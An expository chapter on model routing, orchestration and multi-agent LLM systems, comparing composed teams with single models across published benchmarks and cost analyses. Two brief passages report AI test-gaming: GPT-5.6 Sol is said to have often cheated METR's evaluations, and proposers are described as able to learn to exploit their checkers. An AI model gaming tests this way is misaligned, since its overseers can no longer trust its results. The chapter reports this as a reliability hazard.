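If the question does not contain enough information to choose a solver, a router can choose as the work proceeds. In *ToolOrchestra*, Su, Diao and colleagues (2025) at Nvidia trained a small language model, Orchestrator-8B, with 8 billion parameters, to do this. It reasons about the task, calls one solver, reads the result and decides what to call next, for up to 50 rounds. It can call web search, a program that runs code, specialist models for mathematics and programming, and large general models including GPT-5. The team tested each model on ten sample tasks and had another model summarise the results for the orchestrator. Training rewarded correct answers, low cost, speed and respect for the user's preferences among tools.

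Su and colleagues reported the following results on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many subjects. The costs are averages across this test and a second one, FRAMES.

| Model in charge | What it could call | Score | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Basic tools | 35.1% | 30.2 cents |
| GPT-5 | Basic tools and other models | 21.2% | 17.8 cents |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Basic tools and other models | 34.6% | 52.5 cents |
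| Qwen3-8B, before the extra training | Basic tools and other models | 30.6% | 27.6 cents |
| Orchestrator-8B | Basic tools and other models | 37.1% | 9.2 cents |

These are Nvidia's own figures. The saving is much larger than the two-point gain over GPT-5. The second row is the most surprising: GPT-5 did far worse once it could delegate to other models. It sent too much of the work to GPT-5-mini, a weaker model from the same family. Qwen3-8B, though much weaker than GPT-5, did better in the same role because it passed most of the work to GPT-5. A model can evidently be good at answering questions without being good at choosing which model should answer them.

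By 2026 companies were selling this kind of routing as a way to cut the cost of agents, which may call a model dozens of times in one task. Nvidia released a free library called NeMo Switchyard in August, with several routers that can change models partway through:

- The stage router looks at recent activity. Severe errors or a long, unproductive search send the next step to a stronger model, and steady progress sends it to a cheaper one.
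- The escalation router starts with a cheap model. A second model watches the work and hands the job to a stronger one if the trouble persists.
- The prefill router works from the request, as older routers do, but takes its signals from the internal activity of a language model reading it. Developers train it to predict each model's chance of success.

Nvidia claims, based on internal tests, that Switchyard keeps the accuracy of the best models at nearly a third of the cost of using Claude Opus 4.8 for everything. In *Who Decides Which Model Runs?*, the industry analyst Nick Patience (2026) objected that no team that cares about cost would use Opus for everything. He also noted from Nvidia's chart that adding one cheap model to Opus cut the cost of the benchmark from about $180 to $95, while adding two more cut it only to $72. So about four-fifths of the saving came from the first addition,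 and enlarging the pool of specialists further added little.

Nvidia's launch partners reported weaker results. Tangedipalli and Singh (2026) tested the escalation router at LangChain, a company that makes software for building agents. Across 145 tasks with many steps, the router cut costs by 74% and lowered accuracy by about six points. Only 7% of the calls went to the stronger, more expensive model, but they accounted for 68% of the cost. The lost accuracy suggests that some of the other calls needed the stronger model too. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, used the stage-routing method and came within 2.8 points of Claude Opus 5 at about 28% lower cost. Both partners have an interest in the results, but both reported losing some accuracy to save money, so Nvidia's claim of no real loss looks optimistic for other kinds of work.

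Tangedipalli and Singh also give a break-even rule. If watching each step costs *j*, and the expensive model costs *d* more per step than the cheap one, routing saves money only when the share of steps that go to the cheap model exceeds *j / d*. For example, if watching costs one cent per step and the price gap is four cents, more than 25% of steps must go to the cheap model. If the two models are so close in price that *d* is no more than *j*, no router can save money.

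### Where routing breaks

Unfamiliar tasks are a problem for a router that looks for the closest match, because it will always find one, even for a task unlike anything in its records. Drexler's solver-building layer helps only if the system detects that no existing solver fits the task, so the router needs a minimum similarity below which it does not choose a solver. If that minimum is too low, the wrong solver gets the task, and if it is too high, the system keeps building solvers it already has. Unfamiliar solvers may be easier to handle. When Su and colleagues replaced the models in their pool with ones that Orchestrator-8B had never used in training, it still beat every other model they tried as the orchestrator. Its score on Humanity's Last Exam fell to 22.0%, but the new pool did not include GPT-5, so poor choices of solver may not explain the whole drop.

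Some tasks belong to more than one type. The taxi question needed a distance and a conversion, and no single solver could have supplied both. Raising *r* does not help, because the break-even formula assumes that a right specialist exists. Either the pool must contain a solver broad enough for the whole request, or something has to divide the request before routing. The tests by Li, Lu and their colleagues assign each question to one model, so they provide little evidence about requests like this.

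A router can also rely on a wrong estimate of how good a solver is. Suppose the builder in the earlier example believes that the specialists score 0.9 on their own tasks, but the true figure is 0.8. With a router that is right 80% of the time, the builder expects an overall score of 0.80 and gets 0.72, which is worse than the generalist. Lucky test results can cause an error of this size, and so can a solver that passes its tests by cheating, as GPT-5.6 Sol often did when METR evaluated it. The journalist Harsh Shivam (2026) points out in *AI agents are changing how companies choose* that an accurate estimate can become wrong when a company updates its model. He adds that a cheap model may fail several times before the router stops using it, and the repeated attempts can use up the money that routing was supposed to save.

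## Dividing a problem and joining the partial results

A request that no single solver can answer, like the taxi question, needs an orchestrator as well as a router. Once the work is divided, the system can also fail because the orchestrator chose a bad division or because correct partial results were lost on the way to the final answer.

### One report, four agents

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, give the example of a financial analysis report that four agents produce together. The example is hypothetical, but it shows what passes between the parts:

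| Agent | Receives | Returns |
|---|---|---|
| A, the orchestrator | The user's request | Instructions for the other agents |
| B, which can search | A request for data | Market news and company filings |
| C, which reads documents | The filings | Key figures, such as revenue and net income |
| D, which can run code | The figures and the market news | An analysis of trends |
| A again | All the intermediate results | The finished report |

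Suppose the company's revenue was $200 million in 2024 and $230 million in 2025. Agent C returns those two numbers, Agent D calculates growth of 15%, and Agent A writes a paragraph about a good year. Now suppose Agent C picks up the wrong line of the 2025 filing and returns the revenue for the first nine months, $170 million. Agent D's code runs without error and shows a fall of 15%. Agent A then writes a paragraph about a bad year, and it can't detect the mistake from the figures it received.

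Tomašev and colleagues say that the group can do financial analysis, which none of its members can do alone. That is true if the agents are limited to the tools in the example. A general model with search and a way to run code could do all four jobs, so the example shows that dividing the work can produce a new capability, but not that the division is necessary.

### Which problems divide well

The report is fairly easy to divide because each agent can do its job without information about how the others do theirs. Agent C, for example, can work without being told which statistics Agent D will calculate. If the user wanted reports on ten companies, ten copies of this set of agents could work at the same time.

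It also helps that the interfaces can be precise. "Revenue for the full financial year, in millions of dollars" is much harder to misunderstand than "the important figures". Even a precise interface can cause errors if a solver does not stick to it. *MASLab* (2025), a collection of multi-agent methods in one code base, analyses AgentVerse, a system that starts by having a language model list, in a fixed format, the agents to recruit. With a small model, Qwen-2.5-14B, format errors accounted for 22% to 57% of the failures on three sets of questions. This was an outlier that the researchers picked out for study, but they saw similar problems in other systems.

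The pieces should also have answers that someone can check. A program can compare Agent C's figures with the filing and test whether revenue minus costs equals profit. Agent A's summary is harder to check, because it can mislead even if every number in it is correct.

The structure of other problems becomes clear only once most of the work is done. Suppose a user asks why the company's profit fell. An orchestrator might assign one agent to sales, one to costs and one to competitors. If the real cause is a change in how the company values its inventory, which shows up a little in sales and a little in costs, each agent will find a minor oddity and report that nothing much happened. Someone who already knew the answer could divide the question sensibly, but little work would remain by then.

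An orchestrator can respond to this by changing the plan as results come in, as Nvidia's Orchestrator-8B does. Common products seem to adapt less. In *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield*, Rong He (2026) analysed public records of 8,058 sessions with two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex. In about 8% of the sessions that used any tools, the agent handed work to a subagent, usually early or not at all. The odds of a first handoff fell by about 3% with each doubling of the material the agent had accumulated, even though accumulated material is the usual reason for dividing work. Rong He cautions that the longest sessions may have been ones that never suited division, so this is evidence against strong adaptation but does not rule out a weaker kind.

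Choosing how to divide a problem is itself a poorly defined task, because there is often no way to test whether a division is good until the results arrive. A system built almost entirely from solvers for well-defined problems can therefore still depend on a part whose task is much less well defined.

### Factored cognition

Ought, a research organisation, ran some of the first experiments on how far problems can be divided. Its hypothesis, factored cognition, was that people could break hard thinking into small pieces and have others complete each piece without seeing the whole. In 2018 it was building Mosaic, a web application in which participants answered questions by asking further questions, and Relay, which let them divide problems without that structure (Ought, 2018). By late 2019 it had moved from dividing tasks to dividing the evaluation of an expert's work.

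Ought (2020) tested this with film reviews by Roger Ebert. An expert read a whole review and wrote a claim about it, for example that the film takes a progressive view of gender relations. Each claim was either very probably true or very probably false. The expert then supported the claim with subclaims, and the subclaims with quotations. A second expert added quotations that undermined the argument. Each judge saw one step of the argument and estimated how likely it was to hold. The claim passed only if every step passed.

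Judges who saw a claim with no evidence did no better than chance. With two levels of evidence, 11 of the 49 claims passed, and ten of those were true. But 14 of the 24 true claims failed. Overall the method classified 69% of claims correctly, and this figure overstates its accuracy because the researchers chose the passing marks after seeing the judgments. With two other settings they reported, accuracy was 59% and 55%. Judges often disagreed widely about the same step.

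Some of the mistakes came from poorly written claims, which better quality control could fix. Others came from dividing the problem. One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotations called them "kids" and "brats", and judges who saw only those words found the claim plausible. The reviewer meant immature people in their twenties, but the evidence for that was scattered through a review of perhaps 5,000 characters, and no 200-character quotation could convey it. In another review, a long paragraph made it clear that the critic liked the film, although no single sentence did. Ought expected larger trees to help with such cases, but larger trees also have more steps, and under Ought's rule one bad judgment at any step was enough to reject a true claim.

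EleutherAI, a research group that works on open language models, later tried the idea on GPT-3, a language model from 2020. The task was arithmetic with expressions nested inside one another. Solving the problems in several steps was much better than answering directly, but it also got worse quickly as the nesting deepened:

| Levels of nesting | Accuracy in steps | Accuracy of direct answers |
|---|---|---|
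| 1 | 66.4% | 15.4% |
| 2 | 39.5% | 4.4% |
| 3 | 17.2% | 1.6% |

The model was about four times as accurate at one level, and nearly eleven times as accurate at three, when it worked in steps. Arithmetic is about as easy to divide as any problem can be, but the model still failed five times out of six at three levels because every step had to be right.

### How errors build up in a chain

If a task has *n* steps, each step succeeds with probability *p*, and one wrong step ruins the result, the whole task succeeds with probability *pⁿ*. When each step succeeds 95% of the time, a ten-step task succeeds about 60% of the time, and a hundred-step task about 0.6% of the time.

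A checker can improve this a lot. Suppose it catches 80% of errors and sends the step back for one more try, and the retry is as likely to succeed as the first attempt. The probability that a step ends up right is then

*0.95 + 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.988*

and the chain of ten succeeds 0.988¹⁰ = 89% of the time.

This calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the checker never rejects correct work. False alarms lower the success rate modestly. If the checker also rejects 10% of correct answers, a few of the needless retries will introduce errors, and the chain will succeed 84% of the time. Errors that are not independent lower the rate more, since a model that misreads a filing once may well misread it the same way again. If only half of the retries after a real error succeed, each step succeeds 97% of the time and the chain 74%. The checker can also share the solver's blind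 spots, particularly if both are the same model, and then it will catch fewer than 80% of errors.

Even at the better success rate of 0.988 per step, a chain of a hundred steps succeeds only 30% of the time, so long chains need stronger correction. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used voting to correct errors in the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With twenty disks, the shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves. Language models that try to write out the whole solution usually succeed with up to five or six disks, but their success rate drops sharply beyond that.

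Their system, MAKER, gives every move to a separate call to a language model. It asks for the same move repeatedly until one answer is *k* votes ahead of any other. If each answer is right with probability *p*, and the wrong answers all agree with one another (the worst case), the vote picks the right move with probability

*pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)*

Suppose *p* is 0.99. With a required lead of three votes, the chance of getting a million moves right is only about 36%, but with a lead of four it is 99%. Because reliability grows so quickly with extra votes, the computation needed for a long task rises only a little faster than the task's length. MAKER also discards badly formatted answers instead of repairing them, because Meyerson and his co-authors suspected that a model that gets the format wrong has often got the reasoning wrong too. It finished the million-step puzzle without an error,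 using fairly small models.

Voting makes things worse if the most likely answer is a wrong one. With *p* at 0.4 and a lead of four votes, the right answer wins only about 16% of the time. The puzzle is also unusually easy to divide. The positions of the disks capture everything about the earlier moves that matters for later ones, so a handoff loses nothing relevant. The experimenters also decided in advance what a step was. Meyerson and colleagues describe finding the best division automatically as a separate open question, and it is the harder one for tasks such as explaining a fall in profit.

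### Proposers and checkers

A solver that is wrong nearly all the time can still be useful if a perfect checker tests its answers. If the solver has a 1% chance of producing a correct answer and makes 500 independent attempts, there is about a 99% chance that at least one is correct, and the checker will identify it.

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, applies this idea to programs. The user supplies a starting program and a second program that scores candidates. Language models propose changes to the starting program, and AlphaEvolve runs and scores each new version. It stores the better versions in a database, which supplies examples for the next round of proposals. One of its discoveries was a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the standard method based on Volker Strassen's 1969 algorithm. Anyone can verify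 this result with algebra, without having to trust the language models.

GenCorrect, the search procedure behind Nvidia's result at the programming olympiad, uses a similar loop, with the contest's scores as its checker. Both approaches separate having ideas from testing them, and both work without anyone dividing the problem itself into smaller problems.

A slightly imperfect checker is much less useful when correct answers are rare. If the proposer is right 1% of the time and the checker accepts every correct answer along with 1% of the wrong ones, about half of the accepted answers will be wrong. A proposer that learns from its scores can also learn to exploit the checker, much as GPT-5.6 Sol exploited METR's tests, so the errors that get through may not be random.

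### What a handoff can lose

There is a mathematical reason to be wary of handoffs. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, base it on the data-processing inequality, a standard result in information theory. Let *Y* be the correct answer, *C* everything available to the first solver, and *M* the message that the solver writes from *C* for the next one. Then

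*I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)*

where *I(Y; X)*, the mutual information, measures how much knowing *X* reduces uncertainty about *Y*. A summary cannot tell the next solver more about the answer than the original did.

This carries over to performance because a solver that has *C* could always write the message *M* itself, ignore everything else, and then do whatever the next solver would have done. So the best possible use of *C* is at least as good as the best possible use of *M*. In the financial example, a filing might mention in a footnote that the company bought a rival in March. If Agent C returns only revenue and net income, Agent D will calculate growth of 15% but cannot infer from those figures that most of it came from the purchase.

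The inequality compares the best possible uses, but real models fall short of them. They often overlook facts in the middle of a long text, and irrelevant material can mislead them, so a model might do better with a good summary than with the original, even though the summary contains less information. The argument also assumes that the message depends only on *C*. An agent that searches the web or runs a program adds information the first solver did not have, although one solver with the same tools could have gathered it too.

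Tran and Kiela tested when a single model loses its theoretical advantage over a sequence of agents. They gave a small model questions that required it to link four facts, and limited its total reasoning to 1,000 tokens. The model either worked alone or was used as a sequence of agents, with a planner splitting the question into steps. The researchers then damaged the input in several ways. The single model was still ahead when they replaced 30% of the input with random tokens, but the sequence was clearly better at 70%. Blanking out tokens had a similar effect. Deleting tokens did not give the sequence a lasting lead, and the single model stayed ahead throughout when the researchers added irrelevant sentences. Few real documents are as corrupted as the 70% case, so the experiment shows that a sequence of agents can overtake a single model, but not that this is common.

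Rong He tried to measure the losses in practice, using 600 records of an AI agent doing research on the web. The agent did use long inputs badly: when its searches turned up four times as many sources, it pursued only about 2.3 times as many. Dividing the work might seem the obvious remedy, because each subagent would have a shorter list to deal with. Rong He's model suggests otherwise. If an agent that receives *b* findings keeps each with probability *C × b^(−δ)*, where *C* is now the chance of keeping a finding that arrives alone, then a tree of agents with *k* levels and *N* findings delivers

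*Cᵏ × N^(1−δ)*

findings to the top. Crowding costs the same however the agents are arranged, because smaller lists bring smaller losses but the losses occur at every level. Each extra level then multiplies the result by *C*. The estimates were 0.34 for δ and 0.57 for *C*. With 100 findings, a single agent would carry about 12 into its answer, and a coordinator with ten subagents would carry about 7.

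The estimate of *C* is shaky. It comes from 550 searches that returned a single result, which the agent mentioned in its next turn 57% of the time. Some of those results were probably useless, so ignoring them lost nothing. The model also depends on a subagent's whole report being as easy to lose as one search result. But the losses could be much smaller than estimated and still matter.

Dividing the work also has benefits. A subagent's false leads disappear when it finishes, whereas a single agent keeps every error in its working record. Shorter records are also cheaper to process. Rong He estimates that a two-level system delivers more for the same money once a task involves more than about 400 findings, though most of the coding sessions involved far fewer.

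A system can also find the right answer and then leave it out of its final reply. Tran and Kiela examined 124 questions that Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash answered correctly alone but wrongly as a sequence of agents. In 23 of them, the right answer appeared in the agents' reasoning but not in the final reply. Working alone, the model also left out a right answer it had reached on 9 of the 72 questions that only the sequence got right, so joining partial results is evidently difficult even inside one model.

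### Why composed systems fail in practice

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of these failures. Six experts read about 150 records of multi-agent systems at work and identified 14 kinds of failure. The researchers confirmed that a language model's labels mostly agreed with those of human experts, then used the model to classify failures in 1,642 records from seven open-source systems. The systems failed on between 41% and 87% of their tasks, which included programming, mathematics and general office-style work.

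The 14 kinds of failure fall into three categories. Cemri and colleagues' percentages add up to 100, so they appear to be shares of all the failures found. Rong He used the same data to count how many records contained at least one failure from each category.

| Category | Most common failures | Share of failures | Share of records |
|---|---|---|---|
| System design | Repeating finished steps (15.7%), not recognising that the task is complete (12.4%), breaking the task's requirements (11.8%) | 44% | 58% |
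| Misalignment between agents | Acting against one's own reasoning (13.2%), drifting off the task (7.4%), guessing instead of asking (6.8%) | 32% | 53% |
| Checking the work | Checking wrongly (9.1%), checking partly or not at all (8.2%), stopping too early (6.2%) | 24% | 55% |

An earlier version of the study had somewhat different shares (41.77%, 36.94% and 21.30%), which later papers such as *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) still repeat.

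Few of these failures are clearly failures of teamwork. Withholding information and ignoring another agent's input together make up less than 3%. The largest item under misalignment, a mismatch between reasoning and action, can also happen to an agent working alone, and so can repeating a step. The study has no comparison group of single agents, so it cannot show how many of the failures came from dividing the work. Cemri and colleagues point out that information can be missing because one agent withheld it, another ignored it, or the system dropped it from the record, so the study may also undercount lost information. In one of their examples, an agent that handled phone accounts did not tell its supervisor what format the username had to take, the supervisor did not ask, and they kept failing to log in.

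Rong He used the records to estimate that about one in sixteen instructions from one agent to another leads to work that doesn't do what was intended. At that rate, ten instructions in a row would all succeed a little over half the time. The estimate relies heavily on one system, Magentic-One, and is probably too high, because a run that is already going wrong tends to generate more instructions.

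The results on checking are the most useful for judging the earlier arithmetic. Several of the systems had an agent to review the work, but many of these reviewers made only superficial checks, such as whether a program would compile. ChatDev, which imitates a software company, produced a chess program that passed review even though it did not follow the rules of chess. A reviewer like that catches far fewer than 80% of the errors that matter. When the researchers added a check against the overall aim of the task, ChatDev's success rate rose by 15.6% with the same underlying model.

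Checks can also be missing between stages. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a chain of agents that had to estimate a probability. The later agents never checked that the earlier ones had found any substantial evidence, and the chain returned a confident estimate.

Cemri and colleagues conclude that better models will not be enough, because even an organisation of capable people can fail if its structure is bad. Their interventions show that structure matters, but most of the records came from GPT-4o and models of similar age, and newer ones are probably better at noticing that a task is finished or a step has already been done. Gaps in what each agent knows should be more persistent, because a better model still cannot use information that nobody passed on. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) extends the list to agents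 that work for different people and keep private information. Some failures are the same as before, such as delegating a job and then not using the result. Others arise only in this setting, such as when an agent has the ability the team needs but the others never discover it.

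## How composed systems perform against single models

A composed system can lose information at every handoff, so it needs an offsetting advantage to outperform one model doing the whole job. Most experiments on this compare a single agent with a team, a composed system whose parts are all language-model agents. Teams win some of these comparisons by wide margins, but several of those comparisons were uneven.

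### What a fair comparison needs

A fair comparison gives the composed system and the single model the same computing power and tools, and uses the strongest single model available. Published comparisons often fail to meet at least one of these conditions.

The most common flaw in these comparisons is that the composed system uses more computing power than the single model. *ORCH* (2026) describes a system in which three models from different developers analyse a question and a further step merges their analyses. It answered 81.3% of questions correctly, against 76.7% for the best of the three models alone. But it took 11.8 seconds per question while the single model took 0.6, and the experiment does not show how the single model would have scored with as much time. The gains can also be too small to distinguish from chance. A review article, *Agentic systems in computational pathology*,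 cites a test in which general-purpose clinical agents used 10 to 100 times as many tokens and gained 0.5 to 8.9% in accuracy, with none of the gains statistically significant.

A composed system can also outperform a single model because it has better tools. In *MedAgentBoard* (2025), a single language model failed to produce a result in half of its attempts at one medical modelling task, compared with 8% for a team called OpenManus. Such teams could often run Python code, which *MedAgentBoard* calls crucial for this kind of work.

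The single-model baseline can also be weak by design. *A Multi-Agent LLM Framework for Personalized Health Checkup Interpretation and Guidance* (2026) compares an orchestrator with a "single agent" that could use only one function per turn. The queries needed 2.31 functions on average. The single agent used exactly the right set of functions on one query out of 120, which was the highest score it could have achieved because only one query needed a single function.

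Four scores are enough to tell where a team's lead comes from:

- A is the score of one agent working normally.
- B is the score of the same agent with as much computing power as the team.
- C is the score of a team made of copies of that agent's model.
- D is the score of a team that also contains specialists.

The lead of the specialist team over the ordinary single agent is then

*D − A = (B − A) + (C − B) + (D − C)*

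where B − A is the gain from extra compute, C − B the gain from dividing the work, and D − C the gain from specialisation. If the four scores are 60, 68, 69 and 72, the team leads by 12 points, but the single agent could have had 8 of them just by working longer. *ORCH* gives A and D without the scores in between.

Anthropic published an account of its own multi-agent research system in June 2025. According to Tran and Kiela's summary, Anthropic attributed much of the apparent advantage of such systems to extra compute. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) cites a figure of 15 times more tokens from the same account but does not state the baseline, so the figure should not be read as a comparison between a team and a single agent. The account is also a company's description of its own product rather than an independent test.

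### Equal budgets on questions that link several facts

Tran and Kiela, at Stanford, tried to measure the gain from dividing the work with compute held equal. Their information-theoretic argument predicts that this gain cannot be positive as long as the single agent makes full use of everything it has. They used four models (Qwen3-30B, a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro) and two collections of questions that require linking several facts, FRAMES and MuSiQue. Each model answered alone and in five kinds of team:

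- In a sequence, a planner splits the question into ordered steps and a different agent takes each one.
- With parallel subtasks, the planner looks for pieces that agents can work on at the same time.
- With roles, two solvers, a fact extractor and a sceptic all receive the whole question.
- In a debate, two agents answer separately and then criticise each other's answers.
- In an ensemble, several agents answer separately and a judge picks one answer.

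Tran and Kiela put the same cap on the thinking tokens of every arrangement, meaning the tokens that go into reasoning before the final answer. These are the average scores over all four models and both collections:

| Cap on thinking tokens | Single agent | Sequence | Parallel subtasks | Roles | Debate | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 32.2% | 36.3% | 37.0% | 28.0% |
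| 500 | 39.0% | 37.6% | 34.2% | 36.5% | 38.0% | 31.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 36.9% | 38.1% | 38.8% | 33.3% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 38.9% | 38.3% | 39.8% | 40.3% | 37.2% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 39.9% | 42.3% | 42.0% | 42.0% |

Tran and Kiela discount the results with a cap of 100 thinking tokens, because that is too few for any useful reasoning. From 500 upwards, the single agent leads on average, although most of the teams nearly catch up at 10,000, partly by using more compute. Single agents tend to stop well below the cap. With Qwen3 on FRAMES and a cap of 10,000, the single agent averaged 1,307 thinking tokens and the ensemble averaged 5,571, and both scored 26.3%.

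The paper concludes that a single agent was the best system, or statistically tied with the best, at every budget above the lowest. This slightly overstates its results. With Gemini 2.5 Pro on MuSiQue and a cap of 1,000 tokens, debate scored 44.4% and the single agent 41.3%. Prompting the single agent to consider several readings of the question raised its score only to 41.4%. However, equal compute is least certain for Gemini, because Google treats the budget as a guide rather than a strict limit. At a cap of 10,000 tokens, the reported usage for a single Gemini 2.5 Flash agent on MuSiQue was 1,687 tokens, while its visible reasoning came to roughly 359.

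In the corruption tests, with 70% of the tokens replaced at random, the sequence scored 22.5% and the single agent 20.0%. According to the paper's appendix, the tests damaged the text that Qwen3 had already written while thinking, not the question. Without the damage, the sequence had scored 22.9% and the single agent 26.0%, so the sequence's score barely changed while the single agent lost almost a quarter of its correct answers. A likely reason is that each agent in the sequence receives the original question again and writes out a short result, which gives the system several fresh starts. This is an advantage of dividing the work, but the sequence's 22.5% was still below the 26.0% that the single agent scored with its reasoning intact.

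Teams also search more widely. On the 72 MuSiQue questions that only a sequence of Gemini 2.5 Flash agents answered correctly, the sequence considered about twice as many people, places and other named things as the single agent did. On the 124 questions that only the single agent answered correctly, the sequence also considered more candidates, and it drifted away from the question.

*ClinicalAgents* (2026) reports a contrary result on medical decisions. It compares a team of agents with a majority vote over seven runs of the same GPT-5.2 model. The team scored 0.511 and the vote 0.458, and the team used about 22% as many tokens. The developers were testing their own system, and voting seems to have been a poor use of compute here, since going from three votes to seven added 0.001 to the score. The comparison still shows that organisation can matter more than the size of the budget. Tran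 and Kiela's questions need no tools and have short answers, so they leave out much of the work for which people build teams.

### Tasks that gain and tasks that lose

Kim and colleagues, at Google and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, tested work that does need tools. They ran nine models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on six sets of tasks. The models worked alone and in four kinds of team. Independent agents worked separately, and a final step joined their outputs without comparing them. Orchestrated agents answered to a central agent that divided and checked the work. Debating agents exchanged messages until they agreed, and hybrid teams combined an orchestrator with some direct contact between agents. The percentages in brackets are changes relative to the single agent's score:

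| Tasks | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | Orchestrated, 63.1% (+81%) | Independent (+57%) |
| Research on the web | 31.8% | Debating, 34.7% (+9%) | Independent (−35%) |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | Debating, 66.4% (+6%) | Independent (−11%) |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | Independent, 35.0% (+2%) | Orchestrated, 27.8% (−19%) |
| Repairing software | 52.2% | Hybrid, 51.1% (−2%) | Independent, 44.4% (−15%) |
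| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 56.8% | Hybrid, 34.6% (−39%) | Independent, 17.0% (−70%) |

Across all the results, teams lowered performance by an average of 0.3%. The small differences for command-line tasks and software repair mean little, because each model and arrangement attempted only 20 tasks.

The structure of the tasks explains the two extremes. To assess a company, one agent can read regulatory filings while another follows the news and a third looks at operations, without waiting for each other. A single agent went through the same sources in turn and covered none of them in depth. To make a stone wall in Minecraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed six blocks on the grid and crafted the wall. An orchestrator divided these three steps among several agents, giving the recipe to one and the crafting to another, and had a third check an inventory that all of them could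 already see. The team spent its budget on messages about the task.

Kim and colleagues also fitted an equation to the results. It suggests that teams stop helping once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of the tasks. The part of the equation that produces this threshold is

*(0.040 − 0.236 × P) × N*

where *P* is the single agent's score and *N* is the number of agents on a logarithmic scale, both measured in standard deviations from their averages. The bracket turns negative when *P* exceeds 0.17, which corresponds to a score of about 45%. The precise figure deserves little weight. The confidence interval for the 0.040 runs from −0.074 to 0.155, so the crossing point could be some way off. Kim and colleagues themselves treat the 0.236 as a pattern, not a confirmed effect, once they allow for the fact that results from the same set of tasks tend to resemble one another. The debating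 teams also improved on office tasks, where the single agent was already at 63%. The general tendency is more believable, and it held in 94% of 16 combinations of models and task sets that they checked.

This work also reports that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times, based on an analysis of the tokens in the agents' working records. Measured by how many tasks the teams got wrong, the amplification was only about 1.1 to 1.3 times for the kinds of team tested.

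It is unclear whether the arrangements used equal compute. Kim and colleagues say that each had the same reasoning budget, averaging 4,800 tokens per trial. But they also report that, for the same number of tokens, single agents achieved 67.7 successes and hybrid teams only 13.6, although their success rates were similar (46.6% and 45.2%). Those figures imply that the hybrid teams used nearly five times as many tokens. If so, extra compute may account for part of the gain in financial analysis, and the losses in Minecraft are worse than they appear.

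### One agent with too much on its desk

The largest lead comes from *Orchestrated multi agents sustain accuracy under clinical-scale workloads* (Klang, Omar and colleagues, *npj Health Systems*, 2026), which tested language models on batches of 5 to 80 unrelated medical tasks. The tasks were finding research abstracts, extracting details from discharge notes and calculating doses. The single agent received the whole batch at once, while in the multi-agent system an orchestrator passed each task to its own worker, which had one tool.

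With five tasks, the orchestrated system was right 90.6% of the time and the single agent 73.1%. With eighty, their accuracy fell to 65.3% and 16.6%. With GPT-4.1-mini, the best of the four models, the single agent fell from 96% to 33.9%, while the orchestrated system fell only from 96% to 91.4%. Extra compute can't explain the orchestrated system's advantage, since the single agent used 65 times as many tokens at eighty tasks. The single agent's model had to process all the work again at each turn, and some of the weaker models failed to return a valid answer.

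Every worker ran on the same model as the single agent, so specialised training can't explain the gap either. The advantage came from giving each task a separate context, the text a model works from. Because the tasks were unrelated, a short program that restarted the single agent for each one might have captured most of the benefit, but Klang and colleagues did not test this. Their models were also small or old when the study was published. Besides GPT-4.1-mini, they used GPT-4.1-nano, Qwen-3-8B and Llama-2-70B, which dates from 2023.

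*OrchBench* (2026), which simulates the execution of plans instead of running every agent, suggests that the advantage of teams over a single agent depends heavily on how much text a model can handle. With a limit of 16,000 tokens, the single agent had to keep compressing its records, and teams scored 0.302 higher on the benchmark's measure of quality. At 128,000 tokens, the teams' lead shrank to 0.007, and the single agent was ahead on plans with 10, 20 or 50 tasks. A longer context can therefore remove one of the main reasons for dividing work, as long as the model uses the extra room well.

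### What orchestration does for stronger models

*Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) compares a single agent with a planner and executor pair on business software. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the pair did 6.8 points better on ERPNext, a program for managing company records, where many tasks involve chains of dependent entries. With the stronger Claude Opus 4.6, the single agent cost less and completed 78.7% of all tasks, compared with 78.8% for the pair. The paper attributes the similar results to the stronger model doing the planning by itself.

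Sourati, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Context, Different Agents*, ran a much larger test with more recent models. The models answered 1,514 questions by searching files, databases, documents and the web. Under orchestration, a planner delegated parts of the question, agents with separate contexts did the work, and a verifier accepted each result or sent it back. The same model filled all the roles, and the agents had the tools that the single agent had. The effect depended on how each model behaved when it worked alone:

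| Models | Behaviour when working alone | Change in accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6 Astra | Nearly always examine the data | −5.0 points | 1.7 times |
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 | Often answer without looking | +22.8 points | 4.0 times |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, GLM-4.7-Flash | Look, but often give up | +1.8 points | 2.3 times |

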